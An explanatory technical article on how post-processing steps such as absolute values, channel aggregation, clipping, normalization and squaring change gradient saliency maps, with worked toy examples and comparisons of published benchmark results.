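# How post-processing shapes gradient saliency maps: absolute values, aggregation, clipping and normalization

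## What happens between a gradient and its picture?

A gradient saliency map shows how strongly a neural network's output depends on each part of its input. For an image classifier, it is usually a heatmap the size of the image, bright wherever a small change to a pixel would greatly affect the classifier's score. For a language model, it is a row of words with colored backgrounds. People use these maps to check whether a model relies on what it is supposed to recognize or on something incidental, such as a watermark in the corner.

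For both the heatmap and the colored sentence, the model produces only a large array of positive and negative numbers. A person or a software library's default settings then determine how those numbers become colors.

### The input gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a classifier simple enough to read directly. If the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values, f(x) = w·x + b, then the size of each weight in w is the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum. Close to one particular image x₀, though, a weighted sum approximates it:

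f(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂f/∂x at x₀

This w is the input gradient, and f is the class score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. One backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, computes the whole gradient.

Each entry of the gradient is a signed rate at which the score changes with one input value. If the entry is +4, raising that value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.04, and if it is −4, the same increase lowers the score by about 0.04. A color image has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so the gradient has three signed numbers per pixel, or 150,528 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

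A word can't be increased by 0.01, so for text the derivative is taken with respect to the embedding, the vector of numbers that represents each token (a word or a piece of one). A sentence then yields a table with one row per token and one column per embedding dimension. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) uses 60 dimensions for one model, so the table is small enough to show in full. Its heatmap for "I hate the movie" shows the absolute values, with a row for each word and a cell for each dimension. For a second model, with 1,000-dimensional vectors, the paper averages each word's values into one number. A model with 4,096 dimensions would produce 49,152 numbers for a twelve-token sentence, and a reader who wants to know which words mattered wouldn't need most of them.

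An image gradient has three numbers per pixel, as does a screen. But the gradient can't be displayed directly, because screen values run from 0 to 255, while gradient values can be negative and have no fixed range. One could map zero to mid-gray and show the three gradients as red, green and blue. The picture would be accurate but nearly unreadable, since a magenta dot, for example, would mean that the score rises with more red and more blue and falls with more green.

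### Five steps from numbers to colors

Write G for the array of gradients. The usual route to a picture applies five functions to it, starting from the innermost:

picture = K(N(C(A(S(G)))))

1. S handles the sign. It replaces every g by its absolute value |g|, or keeps only the positive values, or leaves G alone, which gives a signed map.
2. A aggregates: it reduces the values at one position to a single number, for instance their sum, their maximum or their norm.
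3. C clips. Every value above a chosen percentile q becomes q.
4. N normalizes. Min-max normalization computes (m − min)/(max − min) for each value m; max-abs normalization divides each value by the largest absolute value in the map.
5. K looks up a color for each number, on a ramp from black to white or on a diverging scale with a neutral color at zero.

Simonyan and colleagues took absolute values and then kept the largest value across the three color channels. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) describes a longer process, which takes absolute values, sums them over the color channels, caps the sums at the 99th percentile and scales them to the range from 0 to 1. These steps come from *SmoothGrad* (2017), in which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues proposed averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image and also reported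 what they had learned about displaying the result. They warned that the choice of color for a value "can have a large effect on the resulting impression of the visualization".

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) also write the processing as a composed function. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, they define it as bilinearUpsample(rescale(abs(·))), where bilinearUpsample enlarges a small map to the size of the image. Unlike the list above, they apply the whole function to the map of each channel in the network's inner layers before adding the maps up, so every channel enters the sum with the same range, however small its raw values were. *There and Back Again* (2020) likewise treats the element-wise filter (S) and the aggregation function (A) as separate parts that researchers can combine in different ways.

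This example uses five invented pixels to show the arithmetic. It caps values at 12 instead of at a percentile, which would need many more pixels to be meaningful.

| Pixel | Channel gradients | Sum, then absolute value | Absolute values, then sum | The latter, capped at 12 | Divided by the largest | Same, without the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +4, −4, 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
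| B | +1, +1, +1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| C | −2, −1, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | +30, +20, +10 | 60 | 60 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

On a gray scale from 0 to 255, pixel B has a brightness of about 64 with the cap and about 13 without it. At 13, it is hard to distinguish from pixel D, which is black.

Most of these steps permanently discard information. Taking absolute values makes B and C identical, although brightening B raises the score and brightening C lowers it. Aggregation turns three numbers into one, so a 3 could have come from (1, 1, 1) or from (3, 0, 0). After clipping, E's original value could have been 60 or 12.1. Anyone who keeps the minimum and maximum can undo normalization exactly, but without them the overall size of the gradients is lost, and a map whose largest value was 60 can look the same as one whose largest value was 0.006. An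 ordinary gray color scale then rounds the values to at most 256 levels.

### Why the order matters

Pixel A has the gradients +4, −4 and 0. Summing first and then taking the absolute value gives

|4 + (−4) + 0| = 0

and the reverse order gives

|4| + |−4| + |0| = 8

So the same pixel is either black or the second brightest of the five. In general, the first result never exceeds the second, and the two are equal only when no two channels have gradients of opposite sign.

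Both numbers are correct. The plain sum is the rate at which the score changes when red, green and blue all rise by the same amount, and for pixel A that rate is zero. The sum of absolute values is the fastest rate at which the score can change when each channel may rise or fall by that amount, and making A redder and less green achieves it. A caption that mentions only "absolute gradients, summed over channels" could refer to either.

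Some researchers deliberately choose whether to take absolute values before or after aggregating. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) averages a saliency map over named regions of an image, such as a horse's mane or a watermark, and takes the absolute value only afterward. Opposite signs within a region then cancel, so a region whose pixels share a sign ranks above one with strong but mixed values. This aggregates over pixels rather than channels, but the arithmetic is the same.

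Taking absolute values before aggregation can also make a map less specific to a class. Grad-CAM weights the channels of an inner layer by their gradients and adds them up. If absolute values are taken before this addition, channels that count against a class no longer cancel those that count for it. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) reports that the resulting maps showed silhouettes of prominent objects that had little to do with the predicted class. In images with objects of two classes, the maps highlighted both, whichever class they were meant to explain.

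Order matters less for some other pairs of steps. In a non-negative map, dividing by the maximum before clipping at a given percentile, instead of after, changes every value by the same factor, so the picture is dimmer but its proportions are unchanged. Order matters more for sign handling and min-max normalization. If normalization comes first, it moves the lowest value to 0, so taking absolute values afterwards has no effect.

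### Two other scores that enter the chain

Many experiments on post-processing use attribution scores slightly more elaborate than the raw gradient. One is gradient times input, which multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding input value. In a linear model without a constant term, these products are the exact contributions of the inputs and add up to the model's output.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x, then multiplies the average by x − x′. The resulting scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

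Both methods still give three signed numbers per pixel, so their scores need the same post-processing. Summing the channels of an integrated-gradients map preserves the map's total, but taking absolute values does not. For example, contributions of +4, −4 and 0 add up to no net change in the output, but their absolute values add up to 8.

With text, readers can't always tell from a method's name whether aggregation has already happened. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) describes gradient times input as the element-wise product of embedding and gradient, which gives a vector for each token. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing language models by their attributions, uses the dot product of the two, which sums that vector to one signed number. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies integrated gradients to token embeddings, with the mask token's embedding as the baseline.

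Papers differ somewhat on where an attribution method ends and post-processing begins. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations* counts multiplication by the input as post-processing, and argues against it because it artificially sharpens the picture. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* uses the term for adding noise to the input and averaging the results, as SmoothGrad does. Multiplication requires the input as well as the finished scores, and averaging over noise requires further passes through the model, so it seems cleaner to count both as part of the attribution method.

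### Processing for the eye and processing for a number

People post-process scores either to show the map to a person or to evaluate it with a program, and these purposes are easy to confuse. The program might compare the map with a mask, or black out the pixels with the highest scores and measure how far the model's output drops.

Processing matters for display because viewers see only the picture, not the scores behind it. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) showed ophthalmologists pairs of maps drawn from identical scores for a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Changing only the drawing produced preferences of roughly two to one. They left out text because, they argued, a reader can simply be given one number per word. With embeddings, however, someone must first choose how to reduce each word's scores to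 one number.

Normalization changes how a map looks but has no effect on a rank-based evaluation metric, because the metric uses only the order of the scores and normalization preserves that order. Clipping can at most create ties at the top. Sign handling and aggregation do change the order. In the table above, pixel A ranks second of five if we take absolute values before summing, but a plain signed sum ties it with the blank pixel D and puts it behind B.

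Normalization can serve both purposes within a single study. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) combines maps from several attribution methods into one. The maps have different scales, and without normalization one method dominated the average, so normalizing them first changes the result. The combined map is then normalized again to fill the full color range in the figures, which changes only its appearance.

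Srinivas and Fleuret's 2019 experiments had already shown how much evaluation can depend on post-processing. With absolute values and rescaling, their maps did well on tests that remove pixels from photographs. They did poorly on a task that involves choosing which pixels to erase to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3, where evidence for and against each digit matters. Dropping both operations reversed the pattern. They advised choosing the post-processing to suit the metric. This is sensible for someone with one application in mind, but it makes methods harder to compare because each score then depends on both the method and its processing.

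Newer results are similar. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) studies models that read heart recordings. Absolute values worked well for scores computed on the standard twelve-lead recording, but for scores carried over from that recording to a three-dimensional reconstruction, they lowered a rank correlation to −0.07, slightly worse than no correlation. In *READ* (2026), which attributes the decisions of video models, the method's post-processing lowered a faithfulness score from 0.174 to 0.154 on the Something-Something v2 dataset but raised faithfulness on Kinetics-400. The published method keeps the post-processing on both datasets for consistency.

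## What does taking the absolute value throw away?

Taking absolute values gave pixels B and C in the five-pixel example the same value, although the class score responds to them in opposite directions. How much a reader loses depends on what that direction means, which is easy to misinterpret.

### What the sign means

The sign of an input gradient shows only whether the class score rises or falls when the input value increases. It doesn't show whether the pixel's current value is evidence for or against the class.

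Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes balls. A dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients, because brightening the ball would make it harder to distinguish from the background. A white ball on a dark background has positive gradients, even though the ball is the evidence in both images.

Suppose a toy classifier scores an image by the contrast between the ball and the background, |b − g|, where b is the brightness of the ball and g is the brightness of the background, each from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Both images below get a score of 0.8.

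| Region | Brightness | Gradient | Absolute value | Gradient times input, black = 0 | Gradient times input, mid-gray = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark ball | 0.1 | −1 | 1 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Its light background | 0.9 | +1 | 1 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Light ball | 0.9 | +1 | 1 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Its dark background | 0.1 | −1 | 1 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

The sign of gradient times input comes closer to meaning "for or against", but only relative to the brightness represented by zero in the encoding. If black is 0, the dark ball gets −0.1. This means that its slight brightness lowers the score by 0.1 compared with a fully black ball, not that the ball is evidence against "ball". A fully black ball would get a product of zero and be missing from the map, as Smilkov and colleagues point out. If the encoding instead subtracts 0.5 from every value, so that mid-gray is 0, all four products become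 +0.4.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a difference between local and global attribution. Its example is a linear model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 in x₁ and $1,000 in x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more capital if invested in x₂. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the capital comes from x₁. The two measures can also differ in sign. If x₂ were a debt of $1,000, its gradient would still be +10, but its contribution would be −$10,000.

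### The case for dropping the sign

Smilkov and colleagues say that whether to take absolute values depends on the dataset. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digits are always white on black, so a positive gradient always means that more ink at that pixel would raise the score. If the pixel is already inked, the existing stroke helps, and if it is blank, a stroke is missing. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found in 2017 that absolute values gave clearer maps.

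They suggest, as a possible explanation, that object recognition mostly ignores changes in color and lighting. The gradient's sign then depends on whether an object is lighter or darker than its surroundings. In the toy example, a signed map would show the two balls in opposite colors, although the classifier treats them identically. The absolute values are the same in both images.

This is a good argument if the reader only wants to know where the model is sensitive, but it does little to show whether the sign is useful for other questions. The evidence for it is Smilkov and colleagues' visual judgment of the maps.

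Ancona and colleagues' experiments suggest another reason why absolute values might look better. They set random groups of input values to zero and compared the resulting change in the score with the sum of the attributions for that group, using 100 groups of each size per input and 1,000 inputs per dataset. On Inception V3, an image classifier of the same architecture that Smilkov and colleagues used, every gradient-based method was poor at predicting the sign of the effect. If many of the signs are wrong, a signed map scatters positive and negative specks over the same area, and taking absolute values hides the errors. (These were signs of contributions, such as gradient times input, so the result bears only indirectly on raw gradients.)

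### The case for keeping it

Ancona and colleagues also objected to absolute values on the basis of these experiments. On several simpler models, sums of signed attributions correlated almost perfectly with changes in the score for at least some group sizes. They concluded that inputs can contain negative evidence and that a method can report it correctly. In one MNIST example, removing the pixels with the most negative scores raised the output. They left ordinary saliency maps out of their comparison because the absolute value makes negative evidence impossible to detect.

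Sundararajan and colleagues are more selective about which negative scores a reader needs. They noticed two ways in which these scores arise:

- Some lie right beside positive scores, as part of the same feature. This probably happens because the network detects edges. A simple edge detector subtracts the brightness on one side from the brightness on the other, so its gradient is −1 on one side and +1 on the other, and both belong to one piece of evidence.
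- Occasionally, an entire feature has negative scores. It counts against the predicted class.

Negative scores are worth showing when they mark a feature that counts against the class, but they mostly add clutter when they only mark the negative side of an edge. In their photograph of a fireboat, all the negative scores were next to positive ones. One can't know which case applies before looking, so they recommend showing experts both signs at first, then suppressing the negative scores if those are mostly redundant.

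Their scores came from integrated gradients. This matters for the second kind because, with a raw input gradient, a coherent negative region could be a dark object that the model recognizes correctly, like the dark ball. It would then be a mistake to read the region as evidence against the class.

Sundararajan and colleagues also warn that ignoring the sign can make maps from very different networks look alike. This claim needs to be examined separately.

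### Separate maps for positive and negative gradients

Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, propose drawing two pictures. The positive map keeps the positive gradients and sets the rest to zero. The negative map does the same after flipping every sign. Each then takes the largest value across the three color channels:

positive map = max over channels of max(g, 0)

negative map = max over channels of max(−g, 0)

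The positive map highlights pixels that should become brighter to raise the score, and the negative map highlights those that should become darker. A pixel with channel gradients of +4, −4 and 0 has a value of 4 in both maps.

They also define a stricter pair of maps that compares the predicted class with the others. The active map keeps a gradient only where the predicted class has the highest gradient of any class, so brightening the pixel raises the predicted class's score more than any other's. The inactive map keeps a gradient only where the predicted class has the lowest gradient.

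To test the maps, Llorente and colleagues replaced pixels in order of importance and recorded how often the model kept its original prediction. Such tests usually use a single replacement color, but they chose the color by sign, using black for the positive and active maps and white for the negative and inactive ones. They tested a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet). The numbers are areas under the resulting curves, and a lower number means predictions changed sooner.

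| Model and dataset | Black: absolute | Black: positive | Black: active | White: absolute | White: negative | White: inactive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Small network, Imagenette | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
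| Pretrained ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Pretrained ConvNeXt, Imagenette | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

Every sign-aware map beat the absolute-value map. The active and inactive maps also consider the other classes, but this didn't help much. The active map never beat the simpler positive map, and the inactive map beat the negative map only once.

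Llorente and colleagues conclude that the sign helps to find the pixels that matter more to the network, but their test supports a narrower claim. It shows that the sign was informative about which way turning a pixel fully black or white would move the prediction, which is useful to know because a gradient describes only tiny changes. The test doesn't quite support the broader conclusion because it favors the positive map from the start. Blackening a pixel with a positive gradient should lower the score, and blackening one with a negative gradient should raise it. An absolute map includes both kinds of pixel, so some of its replacements work against the others.

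### Absolute value, square, positive part or signed display

Separate maps are one of several ways to handle the sign. The table below shows the four common treatments applied to five invented gradients, with each result divided by the largest magnitude in its column.

| Gradient | Absolute value | Square | Positive part only | Signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| +3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
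| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Like the absolute value, squaring removes the sign. When each pixel has a single value, both operations rank the pixels in the same order, so a rank-based metric gives them the same score. The resulting images differ because squaring makes everything below the maximum darker. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests the squared gradient and the signed gradient as separate variants.

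Keeping only the positive part makes −6 indistinguishable from 0. A signed display keeps the two values distinct, but it needs a color scale with a clear neutral point. Llorente and colleagues complain that rescaling signed gradients to ordinary grayscale turns zero medium gray, which makes irrelevant pixels look moderately important. Signed values are also awkward to rank. When pixels are sorted from highest to lowest, −6 comes last in the signed column, behind a pixel that has no effect, but ties for first in the absolute column.

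Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, compared some of these treatments on five attribution methods: SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Guided Integrated Gradients, BlurIG and Guided Backpropagation. They made versions of each method that used only positive gradients, only negative gradients or absolute gradients. They then divided each version's result by the original method's result and averaged the ratios over the five methods. A ratio of 1 means no change.

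The table gives ratios for ImageNet-S with ResNet-50, skin-lesion images with EfficientNet, and Places365 scene photographs with DenseNet-161, in that order. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how the model's output falls, so lower is better. Insertion adds them to an empty image, and higher is better. Higher is also better for RCAP, Huang and Liu's own metric.

| Gradients used | Deletion | Insertion | RCAP |
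| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive only | 0.94 / 0.96 / 0.89 | 1.05 / 1.00 / 1.10 | 1.71 / 1.00 / 2.26 |
| Negative only | 1.08 / 1.02 / 1.11 | 0.98 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 1.34 / 0.98 / 1.73 |
| Absolute | 1.05 / 0.98 / 1.03 | 1.11 / 1.01 / 1.12 | 2.00 / 0.98 / 1.64 |

No treatment did best on both deletion and insertion. Positive gradients did best on deletion for all three datasets, while absolute gradients made deletion slightly worse on two of them. Absolute gradients had a small lead on insertion. Most surprisingly, maps built only from negative gradients lost just 2% on insertion.

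ImageNet-S includes object outlines, so location could be checked directly. Positive-only and negative-only maps both had ratios of 1.01 on one measure of agreement with the outlines and 1.00 on the other. This would be expected if negative gradients mostly sit beside positive ones, as Sundararajan and colleagues observed. Absolute gradients improved one measure by 9% and worsened the other by 1%.

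The RCAP results warrant more caution. The metric multiplies the model's confidence in an image containing only the top pixels by those pixels' share of the map's total brightness. Setting many values to zero increases that share whether or not the remaining pixels are well chosen. On two datasets, negative-only maps scored 34% and 73% higher on RCAP but worse on both deletion and insertion, so the gains probably come mostly from darker backgrounds. Huang and Liu take the overall pattern as support for using the magnitude of both signs, which seems fair for insertion.

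A newer ablation compares a signed map with its positive part. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) builds a saliency map as a weighted sum of the image regions that drive each position in a network's last convolutional layer. Each region is called the position's "instance-specific effective receptive field", or iERF. One version weights each region by the position's score for the class minus its average score over all classes, keeping the sign. The other uses the same weights but sets negative ones to zero. The ablation addresses much the same question as clamping input gradients would, although these weights are deep inside the network.

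| Metric (752 images) | VGG16, signed | VGG16, clamped | ResNet50, signed | ResNet50, clamped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightest point on the object | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.958 | 0.953 |
| Share of positive relevance on the object | 0.404 | 0.561 | 0.439 | 0.576 |
| Sparseness | 0.748 | 0.788 | 0.629 | 0.724 |
| Fidelity | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.078 | 0.082 |

Clamping put far more of the map on the labeled object but barely changed fidelity, the correlation between the scores of removed pixels and the resulting drop in the output. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the signed map for "cat" showed negative responses where the dog was, and clamping suppressed them. This makes the cat easier to find, but it removes the information that would explain why the model hesitated between the two animals, and a metric based on the cat's outline doesn't measure this loss.

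### Before or after averaging

With a single gradient, it makes no difference when one removes the sign, apart from possible cancellation between color channels. With SmoothGrad it does, because gradients from different noisy copies of an image can have opposite signs. Suppose there are two copies:

| Pixel | Gradient, copy 1 | Gradient, copy 2 | Average, then absolute value | Absolute values, then average | Average, then square | Squares, then average |
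| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | +5 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Q | +2 | +2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

If the gradients are averaged across the copies before the absolute value is taken, opposite signs cancel, so P is black and Q is the important pixel. Taking the absolute value first preserves the typical strength of the response regardless of sign, which makes P brighter than Q.

Averaging first better fits SmoothGrad's original purpose. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that gradients fluctuate sharply over tiny, meaningless changes to the image, and they wanted averaging to cancel those fluctuations. The method should therefore suppress Pixel P, but squaring first prevents this.

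Squaring first nevertheless worked much better in the Remove-and-Retrain benchmark. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average color, and trained new ResNet-50 classifiers on the altered images, five for each condition. If a ranking puts the informative pixels first, the new classifiers should do badly. The baseline is a random ranking. With a random 90% of each ImageNet image's pixels replaced, new classifiers still reached 63.53% accuracy, compared with 76.68% on intact images.

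On ImageNet, a food dataset and a bird dataset, plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. Classic SmoothGrad, which averages the estimates from 15 noisy copies of the input, did worse than a single estimate. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each estimate before averaging, did far better than the single estimates and the random ranking. The original SmoothGrad paper doesn't describe this variant, but Hooker and colleagues found that it was the default in the method's open-source code. Srinivas and Fleuret later chose it as a baseline because of its results on this benchmark.

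One other method did about as well: VarGrad, which scores each pixel by the variance of its gradients across the noisy copies. A standard identity connects the two:

average of the squares = square of the average + variance

For P this is 25 = 0 + 25, and for Q it is 4 = 4 + 0. SmoothGrad-Squared is therefore the square of classic SmoothGrad plus VarGrad. VarGrad succeeds without the average, which suggests that the fluctuations SmoothGrad was supposed to remove carry information about which pixels matter. Huang and Liu use the same idea in their method, which takes absolute values before averaging and then dims pixels whose gradients vary little between copies.

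However, the comparison with classic SmoothGrad changes two things at once. Classic SmoothGrad, as Hooker and colleagues write its formula, keeps the sign, so a pixel with a strongly negative average ranks last and stays in the image longest. Squaring moves that pixel to the top and also adds the variance, so part of the gap may come from dropping the sign. Llorente and colleagues also object that the benchmark's retraining changes the weights, so the result no longer describes the model that produced the map. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but argue that without retraining one can't separate lost information from the effect of feeding a model images unlike any it was trained on.

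Papers use the name "SmoothGrad Squared" for both orders of squaring and averaging. Hooker and colleagues square first, which gives pixel P a score of 25. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) cites them for the method but defines it as the element-wise square of SmoothGrad, which means averaging first and gives P a score of 0.

Their experiment also shows how much squaring can matter when a metric uses the size of the scores. They trained a classifier on birds against sky and dogs against bamboo, so that it learned to rely on the background. They then compared its maps with two ground-truth masks using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look. SmoothGrad scored 0.63 and its squared version 0.063 against a mask that marks the whole background as equally important. Squaring darkens all but the strongest pixels, making the map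 less like a uniformly bright background. The squared version scored higher, 0.89 against 0.83, on the other mask, which weights the background by the method's own attribution for a background without an animal.

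## How do three color channels become one value per pixel?

Gradients can cancel across a pixel's color channels, just as they can across noisy copies of an image. The aggregation rule determines whether they cancel, and the pixel ranked most important in an image can differ between common rules.

### The common rules

The table applies eight rules to four invented pixels. The brackets give each pixel's red, green and blue gradients.

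| Rule | A (4, −4, 0) | B (2, 2, 2) | C (−5, 0, 0) | D (1, −1, 1) | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed sum | 0 | 6 | −5 | 1 | B |
| Absolute value of the sum | 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 | B |
| Sum of absolute values (L1 norm) | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | A |
| Largest absolute value | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | C |
| L2 norm | 5.7 | 3.5 | 5 | 1.7 | A |
| Squared L2 norm | 32 | 12 | 25 | 3 | A |
| Drop negative values, then sum | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 | B |
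| Drop negative values, then L2 norm | 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 1.4 | A |

Pixel A falls from first to last if its gradients can cancel, as in the earlier example. Pixel C ranks first by largest absolute value but disappears if we drop negative values.

Some of these rules are tied to each other. For any color pixel,

largest absolute value ≤ L2 norm ≤ L1 norm ≤ 3 × largest absolute value

so these three can differ by a factor of three at most. The absolute value of the sum has no such lower limit.

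### What each rule assumes about color

Simonyan and colleagues interpret the size of the gradient as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. For a gray pixel, it is obvious what a small change is. For a color pixel, it depends on how one measures a change in three values at once, and most of the rules correspond to a particular way of measuring it. Each gives the largest change in the score that a limited change to the pixel could produce, if the gradient stayed constant:

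| Allowed change to the pixel | Rule that gives the largest effect | Best change for pixel A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All channels move together, by at most 1 | Absolute value of the sum | No change has any effect |
| Each channel moves freely, by at most 1 | Sum of absolute values | Red +1, green −1: effect 8 |
| The color moves a distance of at most 1 in red-green-blue space | L2 norm | Red +0.71, green −0.71: effect 5.7 |
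| The sizes of the three changes add up to at most 1 | Largest absolute value | Red +1: effect 4 |
| Each channel may only rise, by at most 1 | Drop negative values, then sum | Red +1: effect 4 |

The right choice therefore depends partly on the images. When a grayscale X-ray is copied into three identical channels to fit a network built for photographs, the channels can only change together. The signed sum is then exactly the gradient with respect to the X-ray's gray value, while norms would also count sensitivity to colors that no X-ray contains. But when the network relies on color, the signed sum can hide important pixels. If shifting a pixel from green to red raises the class score, its red and green gradients can have opposite signs and cancel.

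None of these rules reflects how people see color, since equal changes in red, green and blue aren't equally visible. Squaring the L2 norm adds no assumption about color and only increases the contrast, as squaring a single gradient does.

Simonyan and colleagues chose the largest absolute value across the three channels in 2013 without explaining why. Under this rule, a pixel with gradients (5, 0, 0) gets the same value as one with (5, 5, 5). They used the maps to locate objects. Pixels above the map's 95th percentile served as examples of the object's colors, pixels below the 30th served as examples of the background's, and a segmentation program used both sets to separate the object from the background. This procedure depends only on how the pixels rank by value. It had an error of 46.4% in that year's ImageNet localization contest, although the network was not trained on object locations.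 The winning entry, which was trained on them, had an error of 29.9%.

*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) adds a rule that takes the largest signed value of the three channels. It is easy to confuse with Simonyan's rule, which takes the largest absolute value, but it gives pixel C a score of 0 instead of 5. It also biases the map toward positive scores, which the mean does not. If each of the three gradients were independently as likely to be positive as negative, the rule would return a positive score in seven cases out of eight.

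Tětková and colleagues studied classifiers that detect damaged barley, including kernels with pink markings from a fungal infection. They show the same gradient after averaging the color channels and after taking their maximum. They warn that the choice can change what an explanation means, since some ways of combining channels discard the sign.

### Testing the rules on scenes with known answers

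Testing which rule best locates the pixels a model relies on requires images where those pixels are known. Osman, Arras and Samek (2020) generated such images by computer in *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations*. Each of their 10,000 scenes contains 3 to 10 simple objects on a gray background. The objects come in three shapes, eight colors, two sizes and two materials.

A network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only one object is relevant to the answer, so its pixels form the ground-truth mask. The network answered 98.2% of 39,761 such questions correctly, so it is unlikely to have based its answers on the wrong part of the image. The masks are imperfect because they leave out the objects' shadows, which could help the network recognize a shape.

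Osman and colleagues scored each map in two ways:

mass accuracy = sum of the map's values inside the mask / sum of all its values

rank accuracy = share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask

The average mask covers 428 of an image's 16,384 pixels, so a completely uniform map would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03.

The four invented pixels show how the choice of rule affects the metrics. Suppose A and C belong to the relevant object and B and D to the background, so K is 2.

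| Rule | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute value of the sum | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.75 | 1 |
| L2 norm | 0.67 | 1 |
| Squared L2 norm | 0.79 | 1 |

Squaring the L2 norm raises the mass accuracy from 0.67 to 0.79 without changing the pixel ranking. It gives strong pixels a larger share of the total, and here the two strongest pixels are on the object. If the object consisted of B and D instead, squaring would lower the mass accuracy from 0.33 to 0.21.

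Osman and colleagues tested six rules on three attribution methods. One method was Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides each neuron's share among its inputs according to what they contributed. The table gives the mean scores over the 39,027 questions the network answered correctly.

| Rule | Mass: gradient times input | Mass: integrated gradients | Mass: LRP | Rank: gradient times input | Rank: integrated gradients | Rank: LRP |
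| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest absolute value | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Squared L2 norm | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| L2 norm | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Absolute value of the sum | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Sum, with negative totals set to 0 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

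The squared L2 norm has by far the best mass accuracy for every method. Squaring doesn't change the order of the pixels, so its rank accuracy is the same as that of the ordinary L2 norm, and its advantage doesn't come from how it combines the color channels. The other five rules differ by at most 0.03 in mass accuracy for any method.

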